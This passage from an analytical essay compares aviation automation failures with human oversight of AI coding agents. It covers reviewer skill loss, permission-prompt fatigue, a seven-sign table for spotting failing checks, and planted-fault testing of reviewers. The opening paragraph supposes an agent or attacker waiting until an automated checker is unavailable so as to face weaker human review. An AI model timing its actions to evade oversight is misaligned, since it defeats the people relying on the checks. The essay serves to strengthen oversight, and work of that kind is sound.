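If these rates stayed constant, the organisation with the best checker would catch more errors overall unless the checker was unavailable at least about 19 percent of the time. Letting people lose the skill could then be sensible, and it would be hard to justify making developers read thousands of commands just to stay in practice. But the average assumes that errors are spread evenly over time. An agent or attacker who waited until the checker was unavailable would face people who catch only about one error in five.

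A plan to retrain people after a failure does not remove this danger. Suppose people lose 10 percent of their skill each month and new training takes effect only in the fourth month. To stay above the minimum until then, they need to start 37 percent above it (1/0.9³ = 1.37).

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. First, a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. Second, agents are improving too quickly for habits to catch up. The first reason is stronger, because people may adapt to approving commands by approving them faster, as Anthropic's testers apparently did.

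The two sides are closer than they seem from their slogans. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight, and they propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. These can be added to existing procedures one at a time. The group mainly objects to changing what the agent may do without also checking what has happened to the person overseeing it.

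### Seven warning signs

The cases suggest seven signs that a carried-over procedure may be failing quietly. Each has an innocent explanation that is often the right one.

| Warning sign | In the cockpit | With AI | Measurement | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported measure cannot register the new failure | A workload rating stays normal when the pilot misunderstands the mode | An approval rate barely changes if users miss every danger | Plant the new kind of fault and see whether the figure moves | Another check already covers that fault |
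| Safety depends on an untested human response | Boeing relied on a four-second reaction | OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert | Hold unannounced drills and record the time and outcome | The harm is slow or easy to undo |
| Authority grew after someone judged the risk | Boeing raised the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | AISI kept open internet access for stronger models | Compare current permissions and abilities with those in the last assessment | The assessment already allowed for the increase |
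| People close precursors one by one | Technicians treated false altimeter readings as a maintenance problem | OpenAI did not connect the May sighting with the June alert | Group closed incidents by the safeguard that prevented harm | Better reporting has increased the count |
| Someone calls a change minor and keeps the old approval | Boeing described MCAS as part of an older function | AISI treated a test of new models as routine (a partial match) | Ask an assessor who has not seen the old approval to rate the change | The change really is minor |
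| Overseers no longer practise the task | A long-haul pilot flew by hand for perhaps three hours in six months | A developer approved code in a language he barely knew | Test people without the automation on unfamiliar faults | Nobody will need the skill again |
| Review gets lighter as the work grows | A crew answered "check" on an unstable approach (a partial match) | Written review comments became rarer as output doubled | Track review time and planted faults caught, by volume | The work has become simpler or cleaner |

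The evidence is thin where the two matches are only partial. Unlike Boeing, AISI had no old approval to protect, and the Amsterdam crew was busy for a few minutes rather than overloaded for months. The list also comes from the cases it describes, so it is bound to fit them, and only new cases can show whether it predicts anything.

Most procedures that show one of these signs are probably sound. Suppose an organisation has 50 carried-over checks, five of which are failing. If a sign appears in 80 percent of the failing checks and 30 percent of the sound ones, it will flag four failing checks and about 14 sound ones, so fewer than one in four flagged checks will be failing. Those odds justify spending an afternoon testing a flagged procedure, but not abandoning it.

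Organisations can track some of the signs with data they already collect. In June 2026 the share of Claude Code's command-line users who let some shell commands run without a prompt was growing by about one percentage point a week. An assessment of permission prompts made in January would have been badly out of date by the summer, even if nobody had changed the prompts. Auto mode now sets aside permission rules broad enough to let an agent run any code.

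Grouping incidents by safeguard takes more judgement. If the flights on which false altimeter readings closed a 737's throttles were listed by what prevented a crash, nearly all would have the same entry: the pilots noticed in time. A long list of such entries may suggest that the safeguard works, but it also shows that nothing else would prevent a crash if the pilots failed to notice. In AI, Willison (2026) began his note on AISI's incident with the words "It happened again". A public list of such incidents, arranged by what stopped each one, would show how often an incident was stopped only because a stranger became suspicious.

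Planted faults give the most direct measurement, but a small test can be misleading. If reviewers miss 10 percent of dangerous changes, a test with 30 planted faults will typically show a miss rate of about 5 to 15 percent. A test that small could easily fail to show that the miss rate had doubled. With 200 faults, the typical range narrows to about 8 to 12 percent. A company can run 200 faults through an automated check in minutes, but to test human reviewers without making them suspicious, it would have to spread the faults over many people and weeks.

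Testing people also creates problems that testing software does not. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge individuals. A reviewer who fears a bad score may start rejecting harmless changes. This catches more planted faults, but it slows the work and makes the test less informative. The Aviation Safety Reporting System dealt with a similar fear by protecting pilots who filed reports. An AI company could likewise publish a team's overall miss rate and keep individual results out of performance reviews.
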